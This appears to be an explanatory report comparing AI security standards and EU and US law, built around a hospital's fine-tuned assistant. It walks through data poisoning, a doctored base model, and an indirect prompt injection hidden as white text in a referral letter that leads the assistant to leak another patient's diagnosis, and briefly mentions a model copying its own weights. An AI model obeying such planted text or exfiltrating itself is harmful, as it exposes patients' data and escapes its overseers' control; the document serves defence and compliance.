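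The advice on keeping those copies conflicts. Booth and colleagues suggest considering secure storage of training data, and note under RV.3.1 that reviewing the data later can help find the root cause of a vulnerability. The 2025 edition of the OWASP AI Exchange recommends limiting how much data an organisation stores and for how long. An investigator will want the letters, but every extra copy can leak. The hospital could instead keep a list of record numbers and hashes, since the originals are in the patient records. A changed hash would show that someone had edited a letter after training.

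ISO/IEC 27090 is weaker here because it focuses on outside attackers, and the person who adds letters to the training folder most likely works at the hospital. ISO27001security also criticises this focus.

The OWASP list now comes closer to covering this situation. According to Invicti, the list's 2026 entry on poisoning includes "fine-tuning subversion", and its entry on supply chains includes "artifact-trust failure", roughly the mistake of trusting a file because its name looks familiar. The AI Exchange gives more detail on methods. Under its model ensemble control, for example, the hospital would train several models on different parts of the letters, which few hospitals would pay to do. A poisoned batch would then affect only some of the models, and their answers would start to disagree.

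### How to show where a model came from

SP 800-218A and EN 304 223 call for integrity and provenance, but organisations choose the technique. Engineers have written separate specifications for such techniques.

Model signing lets a recipient check who published a model. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has a specification for it. A large model usually comes in many files, so the signing tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The hospital's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature belongs to the company that made the model. The hospital has to know which identity to expect, because an impostor can also sign a doctored copy, though only under the impostor's own identity. The hospital should also sign its own fine-tuned version and have the server check the signature each time it loads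 the model, which would reveal whether the file was swapped after training.

A signature doesn't show how the publisher made the file. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, deals with that part, and PS.3.2 in SP 800-218A names it as an example. Its build levels depend on how hard it would be to fake the record of how the software came about:

| Level | What the producer provides | What it helps against |
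|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how it built the software | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version |
| Build L2 | The same record, signed by a hosted build service | Changes to the software after the build |
| Build L3 | The same from a hardened service, which isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of its reach | Tampering during the build |

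In the hospital's case, the "build" is the fine-tuning run. The record would name the base model, the training script and the set of letters, each with its hash. Outsiders can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the results, but repeating a training run rarely produces exactly the same weights, so they have to trust the record. SLSA's build levels don't measure the quality of the inputs, so a run on poisoned letters can reach Build L3 as easily as a run on clean ones.

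An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an AI system's components. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's code libraries, to models and datasets. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for both. ETSI lists American guidance on software bills of materials as reading for its supply chain principle, but does not require anyone to produce one.

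The list is most useful when a problem turns up in a component that came from elsewhere. If researchers announce next year that the base model contains a backdoor, the hospital group can search its lists for the model's name and find the discharge assistant, along with any forgotten pilot projects that use the same model. This works only if people fill in the lists in enough detail. An entry that gives the training data as "web text, various" won't help anyone trace a poisoned page. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) covers the wider subject, starting from how AI differs from other software.

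### An instruction hidden in a patient's record

An attacker can also target the assistant while it is in use, without touching the model or its training data. Suppose a clerk files a PDF referral letter in a patient's record. White text at the bottom instructs any AI assistant that reads the letter to look up a local politician's diagnosis and copy it into the note on this patient's next booking. Weeks later, a doctor asks the assistant for a summary and a follow-up visit. The assistant reads the letter and follows the instructions, and the booking system emails the patient a confirmation that includes the politician's diagnosis. The attack requires no break-in and uses only the access the assistant already had.

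| Document | What applies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | PW.1.1: include unwanted content in the threat model. PW.5.1: log, analyse and validate inputs and outputs. RV.1.1: monitor them | What a running assistant may access or do |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Clause 6, on prompt injection and output injection | A clause or annex on agents |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | LLM01:2026, prompt injection. LLM03:2026, excessive agency | Anything a tester can pass or fail |
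| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | ASI01, goal hijacking. ASI02, tool misuse | The same |
| OWASP AI Exchange | 2.2.2, indirect prompt injection | A minimum set of controls |
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | Chapters on access control, document databases and agents | Governance and risk assessment |
| EN 304 223 | 5.1.2-6: limit permissions. 5.2.1-4.1: check inputs. 5.4.2-1: keep logs | Any provision that names prompt injection |

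Under PW.5.1.R2, the hospital should clean or drop any input that has "issues". This is good advice for a web form, but referral letters consist largely of legitimate instructions, such as "Please arrange an echocardiogram", and a filter that dropped every letter containing an instruction would drop most of them. The hospital should still have a filter that looks for white text or phrases such as "AI assistant", but a persistent attacker will find a wording that passes.

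The hospital needs to limit what the assistant can do once it has been fooled, and SP 800-218A offers little guidance on this. Its least-privilege recommendation, PO.5.1.R3, covers training pipelines and model registries, not the booking system. Provision 5.1.2-6 of EN 304 223, which covers permissions, does apply.

Two changes would prevent the leak in the example. The assistant could work under the doctor's login with access only to the record open on the screen, so it couldn't look up the politician. The booking tool could accept a patient, a clinic and a time, and no free text, leaving nowhere to put the diagnosis. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant book the wrong appointment, so the hospital might want the doctor to confirm each one. If the hospital relies on that confirmation to reduce the risk, 5.1.4-3 requires technical measures to make it work.

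Other provisions in EN 304 223 fit this attack less well. Provision 5.2.5-4.1 recommends checking that a model's outputs don't give system operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system". The person who wrote the referral letter is not an operator or an end-user, so on a literal reading the check doesn't cover this attack. The hospital should test for it anyway. Because the hospital can't fully resolve the threat, provision 5.1.3-2 requires it to tell its doctors.

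OWASP covers this attack most thoroughly. Invicti reports that the 2026 entry on prompt injection now includes "cross-modal attacks", where the instructions are in a picture or a recording. A scanned referral letter is a picture, so a filter that reads only text would miss any instructions in it. The assistant can book appointments, so OWASP's agentic list applies too.

The OWASP AI Exchange is more direct about the design itself. It warns against letting a generative model control access, and says this control belongs in the system's architecture. Its *General controls* page calls for operational boundaries that include levels of oversight and a list of actions the AI may never take alone. Cancelling an appointment would be a good candidate for that list. Its *Input threats* page treats forged messages between agents as a separate threat, which would matter if the hospital later added a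 scheduling agent that took instructions from the assistant.

A tester who wants a checklist can use AISVS. Its requirement v1.0-C9.4.3, on replacing an agent's credentials on a schedule, applies to the keys the assistant uses to log in to the booking system. Replacing the keys wouldn't stop the hidden instruction, but it would limit the damage if the instruction got the assistant to reveal one.

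### MITRE ATLAS

A shared name for either attack helps when the hospital reports it to anyone else. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques used against AI systems, with case studies and possible defences. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer intrusions.

MITRE ATLAS gives each technique a code. Poisoning the discharge letters is AML.T0020, using a doctored model falls under AML.T0010 (supply chain compromise), and putting an instruction in the referral letter is AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection). If another hospital reports AML.T0051.001 through referral letters, the security team knows where to look in its own logs.

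ATLAS also presents an attack as a sequence of steps, which suits the leak of the politician's diagnosis. The attacker needed the letter to be filed, the assistant to read it and open another patient's record, and the result to be sent out. Blocking any one of these steps would have prevented the leak, so the hospital can compare which is cheapest to block.

ATLAS is a catalogue of threats to draw on for the threat modelling that PW.1.1 and provision 5.1.3-1 call for, and it contains no requirements to comply with. ETSI lists the ATLAS mitigations page as reading for five of its 13 principles.

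### The documents side by side

ISO/IEC 42001 says little about either attack, but it belongs in the comparison because a customer may see a certificate for it.

| Document | Subject | Life-cycle stages | Audience | Can a tester check it? | Certification | Price | Last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | Model | Finding data to integration | Makers of models and systems, buyers | Partly, but organisations may omit tasks | None | Free | July 2024 |
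| ISO/IEC 27090 | System | All | Anyone who develops or uses AI | No | None | From €233.60 for the final draft | October 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | System | Development and operation | Developers, architects, security teams | No | None | Free | August 2026 |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Model and system | Development and operation | Security and privacy specialists | Only the controls someone has chosen | OWASP advertises one, coverage unclear | Free | Continuous |
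| OWASP AISVS | System | Training data to monitoring | Testers, developers, buyers | Yes | No accredited scheme | Free | Version 1.0 |
| EN 304 223 | Model and system | Design to disposal | Developers, operators, data custodians | Partly, since some requirements are vague | No accredited scheme | Free | December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | All | Organisations that provide or use AI | An auditor checks the management | Yes | €82 in Ireland | December 2023 |

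The price for ISO/IEC 27090 is what DIN, the German standards institute, charged for the final draft in June 2026. The published edition may cost more or less.

Copyright also affects how a team can use these documents. Anyone may copy the OWASP AI Exchange into a company policy without crediting it. The LLM list has a Creative Commons licence, which Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* identifies as CC BY-SA 4.0. Under that licence, anyone who publishes an adapted version has to credit OWASP and use the same licence. The hospital would need permission to paste the text of an ISO/IEC standard into a public policy.

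The documents' publication dates matter more for the hidden instruction than for the doctored model. Advice from 2024 on hashes and access to weights is still sound, but SP 800-218A predates most of the work on agents, so an organisation that relied on it alone would miss the part of the assistant that books appointments.

### Crosswalks, and a mapping that doesn't hold

A crosswalk is a table that matches items in one document with items in another. A good one would let the hospital do a task once and count it under several documents.

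The largest mapping for this subject is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 weaknesses from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. An earlier version, described by its leader, Guilherme Junior, in *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, had 41 weaknesses and 20 frameworks. Those 20 included SP 800-218A, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, but not EN 304 223 or the then-unpublished ISO/IEC 27090. According to Cyber Security News, an appendix to the 2026 edition of the LLM list also links each risk to ATLAS, two NIST documents on AI risk and several other catalogues.

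The earlier version came with a web tool that offers to score an organisation's coverage in 60 seconds. The user ticks the frameworks the organisation follows, and the tool shows which weaknesses those frameworks' controls address. If the hospital ticked SP 800-218A, the score would reflect the document's contents, whether or not anyone at the hospital had checked a letter. Guilherme Junior labels such scores "self-assessed" and reserves a higher grade for organisations that upload evidence for at least 20 entries, but a manager who sees a chart with no gaps may not read the label.

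OWASP's changing codes also affect crosswalks between documents. PS.1.3 in SP 800-218A, on protecting model weights, refers to LLM10, which was the code for model theft in 2023 and is now the code for improper output handling.

Even with the right edition, a match can be wrong. The *SSDF-AI* page of P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply chain risks, matches 39 of the 48 tasks in SP 800-218A to P-SSCRM tasks. Many of the pairs look right. For example, the page matches the testing tasks PW.8.1 and PW.8.2 to "Executable security testing". But it also matches PW.3.1, PW.3.2 and PW.3.3, which deal with data poisoning, data origin and adversarial samples, to G.3.1, "Security-related contract terms".

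Setting security terms for a data supplier and checking the data are separate tasks, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. A company could put excellent security terms in its contract with a supplier and never look at the data. The hospital could compare all 40,000 letters with the patient records and still have no contract terms to show, because it wrote the letters itself.

The mistake probably comes from NIST's reuse of a task number. In the first version of the SSDF, PW.3.1 covered communicating security requirements to outside suppliers. NIST moved that task to PO.1.3 in version 1.1 and later reused PW.3.1 for training data in SP 800-218A. P-SSCRM correctly lists PO.1.3 in the same row, so the PW.3.1 entry seems to be left over from before the number changed meaning.

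Before relying on any pair of items, the hospital can ask whether the same evidence would satisfy both. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 of EN 304 223 and PS.2.1 in SP 800-218A overlap because a published list of hashes satisfies the first and most of the second, which also recommends signatures for later changes to a model. No single piece of evidence would satisfy both items for contract terms and poisoned letters.

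### Which combinations make sense

SP 800-218A, together with the SSDF it supplements, is the most useful document for a company that trains models from scratch. Such a company holds the training data and the weights, and no other document here is as specific about protecting them. The AI Exchange's material on development-time threats supplies methods where SP 800-218A states only the goal. The company should also sign its releases and publish a bill of materials, because customers can't do either for it. EN 304 223 adds duties that begin at release, such as providing patches. The LLM list will add little until the company builds a product around the model.

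A company that adapts someone else's model, as the hospital does, needs one document that covers both building and running the assistant. EN 304 223 is the best base because it is short, free and written mostly as requirements. It is too vague on its own, so the hospital should add PW.3 and PW.4.4 from SP 800-218A for the fine-tuning and the two OWASP Top 10 lists for the hidden instructions. It can then test the finished assistant against Levels 1 and 2 of AISVS.

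ISO/IEC 27090 is optional in that combination. The OWASP AI Exchange reports having contributed 70 pages to the standard, so a team that has worked through the Exchange would be paying for much of the same advice. A hospital already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 may still want ISO/IEC 27090, because its auditors and managers know the ISO family and may take a measure more seriously if it comes from an ISO standard.

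A buyer can't inspect the training folder and shouldn't try to manage the supplier's development tasks. If the hospital had bought its assistant, it would do better to write AISVS requirements into the contract, check the scope of any ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and ask for a signed model, a bill of materials, and evidence on each requirement of EN 304 223. Provision 5.1.2-7 requires an organisation that works with an outside provider to carry out due diligence, and ETSI recommends making sure the provider also follows EN 304 223.

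Using several documents creates duplicate paperwork mainly where they require the same ordinary record. Threat modelling appears as PW.1.1 and 5.1.3-1, staff training as PO.2.2 and 5.1.1-1, and a policy on reporting vulnerabilities as RV.1.3 and 5.2.2-4. Both EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 42001 require an inventory of the AI system's components, and a bill of materials would contain much of it. The hospital should keep one copy of each record, labelled with the code from each document. If it kept separate threat models for the same assistant, they would soon differ, and the one shown to an auditor would probably date from before the assistant could book appointments.

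## What does European law require, and which standards count towards it?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to protect those systems against attack. It also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models. A provider is anyone who develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. This includes a hospital that builds an AI system for its own staff.

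The Act doesn't oblige anyone to follow a particular standard, but authorities must presume that a provider following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. One on quality management has existed since October 2026, but the one on cybersecurity is still a draft.

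### What Article 15 requires

The main security rule for high-risk systems is Article 15(5) (European Commission's *Article 15*). These systems must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit vulnerabilities and alter their use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

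Prompt injection is not on this list, but a provider can't ignore it. A hidden instruction in a referral letter is an input designed to make the model do something wrong, and an outsider who gets the assistant to leak a diagnosis has altered its use.

The rule on attacks by unauthorised third parties does not clearly cover insiders. An engineer with permission to edit the training data is neither unauthorised nor, in the ordinary sense, a third party. But the list of attacks includes data poisoning and does not limit it to outsiders, so a regulator could argue that the provider must guard against employees as well. Accidents fall under Article 15(4), which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from their interaction with people.

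The duty in Article 15 lasts for the system's whole life. A supplier that retrains its chatbot a week after an assessment must ensure the new version complies too, whereas its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would stay valid. Article 13 also helps buyers by requiring the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity the provider has tested for.

Article 15 requires providers to reach an "appropriate" level of security but gives no figures, such as the share of prompt injections that may succeed. Standards will therefore have to define most of what "appropriate" means in practice. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the legal terms with machine-learning research, partly to help the people who write those standards.

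### Which systems are high-risk, and from when?

A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because it is part of a regulated product.

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone (Annex III) | Ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness, emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, or the product itself (Annex I) | AI in medical devices, lifts or toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

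The lender's model that predicts who will repay a loan is in the first group. The bank's fraud detector is not, because Annex III exempts fraud detection from its entry on creditworthiness. The hospital's triage chatbot is in the first group if it sorts emergency patients, and it may also be a medical device. If it is both, the provider follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the new rules aren't explicit about which of the two dates applies, so a cautious provider would plan for December 2027.

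The new dates come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone systems would otherwise have begun less than a week later.

Recital 40 of the regulation attributes the delay to "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and to the slow appointment of national authorities. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reports that the standards were due by August 2025. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet requirements as general as Article 15 with no agreed way to show compliance.

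The delay also helps suppliers of systems already on sale. The high-risk rules apply to a system marketed before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date is enough, so a supplier that sells its first triage chatbot in November 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation doesn't specify whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change in design.

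Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Member states can now fine companies that don't. The requirement goes further than EN 304 223, which only recommends that developers share their test findings. Makers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the article requires a hospital that puts a downloaded open-weight model into a high-risk system to have such an agreement with the model's maker, and an ordinary licence is unlikely to contain one.

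### The fines

myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance reference page, gives the penalty for breaching Article 15 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These are maximums. For a large company the higher of the two applies, so a group with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million. For a small or medium-sized company it is the lower one, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks €300,000 at most. The 2026 regulation extended this gentler rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category.

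National authorities normally enforce these rules, but the Commission's AI Office usually does so when the same corporate group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. If the company doesn't make a correction the office has ordered, the office can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### How a standard gains legal effect

A standard has to pass through several stages before a provider can rely on it in this way. The quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed them. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is partway through ("pr" marks a draft).

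| Stage | What happens | EN 18286 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for a standard and lists the legal requirements it should cover | Requests M/593 and M/613 | The same |
| Drafting | Experts in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, write the text | Done | Done, by its working group on cybersecurity |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies vote and send comments | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | 15 May to 14 July 2026 |
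| Approval | National bodies approve the final text, sometimes without a second vote | Adopted 12 July 2026 | Not yet |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC release the standard | July 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Citation | The Commission checks the standard against the law and cites it in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | Not yet |

The European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to its *General FAQ* on these standards, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers but don't write the text. They review the finished standard, and the Commission can decline to cite it.

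Citation of a standard creates a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission explains shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Following the standard will not protect a supplier if a regulator shows that its chatbot leaks patient records to anyone who asks. The European Ombudsman's description of manufacturers that rely on a cited standard as "automatically deemed compliant" is therefore slightly too strong.

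The presumption also covers only the requirements listed in an annex to the standard, usually called Annex ZA. A provider that follows a cybersecurity standard is not thereby presumed to meet the human oversight requirements. The provider still has to write the technical documentation and go through the Act's assessment procedure, which it carries out itself for most stand-alone systems.

By contrast, providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Otherwise, they must use a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. If a cybersecurity standard is missing, they might have to pay for an outside assessment that the standard would have let them avoid.

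In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took unusual steps to speed up work on the standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its enquiry, there would be no second vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

This saves months, but a mistake spotted during the enquiry can end up in the published text. If prEN 18282 takes this route, the changes that OWASP's volunteers proposed in the summer of 2026 may have to wait for the second edition. A provider could then get a legal presumption for following a clause that reviewers had already found wrong. The remaining safeguard is that the Commission checks the standard before citing it.

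### The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5), and its scope repeats the article's list of attacks almost word for word. Under the draft, a provider starts with its own situation, uses that to identify the risks, and only then chooses measures.

Suppose the supplier of the triage chatbot retrains it every month on corrections from nurses. Under clause 6, the supplier first describes who uses the chatbot, where it runs and what an attacker might want. An annex lists the AI-specific assets to consider and is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements. Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities, and the supplier might find that nobody checks the corrections. Clause 8 covers threats, such as someone sending false corrections until the chatbot ranks chest pain as minor. Under clause 9, the supplier decides how likely and harmful such an attack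 is, and whether it can accept the risk.

It can't reasonably accept this one, so it turns to clause 10, which covers the measures. The clause takes the five verbs of Article 15(5) and goes through them for each type of attack. For the false corrections, the supplier might choose these:

| Type of measure | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept corrections only from nurses who have logged in |
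| Detect | Look for sudden changes from one month's corrections to the next |
| Respond | Stop the retraining and go back to last month's model |
| Resolve | Remove the false corrections and train again |
| Control | Send every patient with chest pain to a nurse, whatever the model says |

In prEN 18282, "control" means a measure that limits the consequences of an attack over time. In ISO/IEC 27001 it means any security measure, so mapping one document to the other by searching for the word will produce many false matches.

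The draft covers language models only briefly. Poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws each have separate headings for all five verbs, while threats to generative AI share a single subclause about a page long. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection but gives the least space to this attack, which a chatbot's supplier has most reason to fear.

Clause 11, on testing, looks more useful. It covers when in the life cycle to repeat tests, how to test resistance to poisoning, what to assume the attacker knows, and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The assumption about the attacker's knowledge can change the result. A chatbot may withstand someone who can only type prompts but fail against someone who has a copy of the weights, so a supplier that tests only the first case can make the chatbot look more secure than it is.

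The standard also has a subclause on acceptance criteria, where EN 304 223 is vaguest. But the subclause is short, and the standard has to suit everything from CV filters to border control, so providers will probably have to set the actual pass marks themselves.

Clause 12 requires the provider to document each of these steps, including the test results and the security information given to the customer in the instructions for use. An authority that suspects a problem can then trace the provider's reasoning from the circumstances to the measures and find any error.

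The introduction sets out four principles for applying the text. The most important lets a provider use alternative measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable" for a given system, as long as it justifies them in its technical documentation. For instance, a supplier that builds on another company's model can't check that model's training data for poisoning, but it could test the model's behaviour more thoroughly and explain why.

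This rule seems sensible because defences in this field become outdated quickly, and a stricter rule would probably have made the standard impossible to follow. The risk is that providers will call a measure "not reasonably attainable" when they just don't want to pay for it. The provider makes the first judgement, and in most cases no outsider reads the justification unless an authority asks for it.

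Another principle is that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, which avoids the over-strict wording of EN 304 223 on withstanding attacks. The remaining two principles are that providers of systems that are not high-risk can also use the standard, and that it does not cover conventional cybersecurity. This exclusion limits the presumption. For example, a thief who copies patient files with an administrator's stolen password is exploiting a vulnerability of the system, but not one that prEN 18282 covers, so the provider has to show by other means that it has protected its servers.

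The draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the planned date of 27 August 2025. National bodies could comment from 15 May to 14 July. The catalogue entry lists no later stage. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027, after the late-2026 target that CEN and CENELEC set when they sped up the work. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If the Commission takes as long to cite this standard, the presumption will be available in the spring of 2027, about eight months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. A provider can already use the draft as a guide, but the text may still change.

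### The quality-management standard, EN 18286

EN 18286 was the first standard published in support of the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities through which providers make sure their products comply. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that the Commission cited the standard on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

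The introduction to this draft standard, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, explains "quality" in an unusual sense, as compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers. The clauses cover the product from design to monitoring after sale, including data management, suppliers, changes to a system and the reporting of serious incidents.

Companies were already being certified to ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission says it did not use that standard for the AI Act because its goals and definitions don't match the Act's. Under ISO/IEC 42001 an organisation largely decides which risks to tolerate, whereas the AI Act is a product-safety law that protects other people. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, but a company that holds one can reuse much of its paperwork, because an annex to EN 18286 matches the clauses of the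 two standards.

EN 18286 does little for security directly. A chatbot supplier that follows it can expect a regulator to accept that it has a proper procedure for testing the chatbot and reacting to incidents, but Article 15 covers whether the chatbot resists attack. Customers have reason to be wary of a supplier that advertises "presumption of conformity with the AI Act" based on EN 18286 alone.

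### Why EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 don't count in the same way

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a European Standard on AI security that consists largely of requirements. Complying with it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the standard came from a British code of practice rather than a Commission request under the Act, and the Official Journal doesn't cite it in support of the Act. ETSI is one of the three bodies that can write harmonised standards, but the Commission asked the other two, CEN and CENELEC, to write those for the AI Act.

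The letters "EN" show only that the European bodies have adopted a document, and they can adopt international standards too. Sweden already sells ISO/IEC 42001 under an "EN" label, and that edition has no special status under the Act either.

ISO/IEC 27090 is further from counting towards compliance. CEN and CENELEC could adopt it as a European Standard, but it contains only guidance, so a provider would have no requirements to conform with. It still has some influence because prEN 18282 uses definitions from its draft, including those of data poisoning and model theft.

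Both documents can still help a provider to comply. Standards are voluntary in European product law, but Article 15 is binding. Under Annex IV of the Act, a provider that doesn't use harmonised standards must describe in detail in its technical documentation how it has met the requirements, and list the other standards it has applied. That list can include EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 27090 and AISVS.

The chatbot's supplier would have to do more than name the standards it follows. It would have to show which attacks it considered, why it chose its measures, how it tested them, what the results were and why the remaining risk is acceptable. A file organised by the provisions of EN 304 223 would cover much of this, but the supplier would have to add the attacks that Article 15(5) names and ETSI doesn't require anyone to consider, such as data poisoning. It would also need real test results, because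 a regulator can't tell whether the chatbot is resilient just from a statement that the supplier follows EN 304 223.

Adam Leon Smith calls this route more complex and costly than following a harmonised standard. That is probably true for a small company without lawyers. The route may be better for a company with an unusual system, since the company can explain its own solution directly instead of arguing that the solution is an acceptable alternative under prEN 18282.

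### How the Cyber Resilience Act overlaps with Article 15

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers "products with digital elements", which means most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and must provide security updates. They must also draw up a software bill of materials, which goes beyond EN 304 223, although the law doesn't expressly require the list to include models or training data.

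The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies in stages. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Many high-risk AI systems are also products with digital elements, so they fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers use the same evidence of cybersecurity for both laws. If the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, the system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Regulation 2026/1744 copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) to make it easier to find.

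The shortcut applies only if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows that the product reaches the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A supplier can't just encrypt its database and publish updates while ignoring poisoned training data. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of high-risk AI systems should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessments. The shortcut therefore lets manufacturers avoid a second procedure, but they still have to do most of the engineering.

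The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, nine days before the main part of the Cyber Resilience Act applies. Strictly speaking, a supplier that planned to rely on the shortcut from the first day would have to show compliance with Article 15 in some other way for those nine days. Authorities seem very unlikely to pursue this.

Some AI systems can't meet Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act. That act excludes medical devices, which have their own security rules, so it doesn't cover a triage chatbot that qualifies as one. It also applies only to products that someone places on the market, which rules out the assistant that the hospital group built for its own doctors. If that assistant is high-risk, the group has to satisfy Article 15 directly.

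### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, including with adversarial attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

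Unlike Article 15, the last of these duties aims mainly to stop people from stealing or tampering with a dangerous model. A provider could fail at this even if every product built on the model worked perfectly. Article 55 doesn't apply to the hospital group, because fine-tuning a model on 40,000 letters takes far too little computation to make the group the provider of a new model.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 regulation didn't postpone the duties because, as White & Case point out, it delays only the chapter on high-risk systems.

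No harmonised standard covers Article 55, and those in preparation are for high-risk systems. Providers can instead use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and which was published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter commits companies to protecting their models. A company must first set a "security goal" that states whom it is protecting them from, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. It then chooses measures to meet that goal.

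An appendix lists the measures. The company should know which devices hold copies of the weights, encrypt those copies, limit and log access to them, and harden the software through which staff use the model. It should also screen employees who can reach the weights, check training data for tampering and have outsiders review its security. The section on insiders also covers attempts by the model to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. Much of this resembles SP 800-218A, but a company that signs the Code has made a public commitment to the Commission. It may replace a listed measure only with one that achieves the same aim.

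The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. According to Recital 41 of the 2026 regulation, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which is one reason the Commission no longer needs to approve them by a formal legal act. Providers may still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, but that article covers companies' representatives in the EU, so the intended reference is presumably Article 55(2). A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it has adequate measures of its own.

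The security commitment ends when a company releases a model's weights to the public, since there is then no point in protecting them from theft. It also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public. These exemptions are reasonable for secrecy, but a downloaded model could still have been tampered with, and the hospital has to check for that itself.

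## When does security guidance become an obligation in the United States and China?

The United States has no general law on the security of AI systems comparable to Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, and no official list of standards that gives a company a presumption of conformity. NIST, OWASP and ETSI can't require an American company to follow their documents, but a customer, a government buyer or a legislature can. A court may also consider a document that the company never agreed to follow.

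| Route | How the document comes to matter | Example | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | The supplier promises to meet it | A hospital requires Level 2 of AISVS | The buyer |
| Procurement rule | Agencies put the same clause in all their contracts | Defence contractors must follow NIST SP 800-171 | The government |
| Statute | A law tells companies to follow standards or explain how they use them | California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general |
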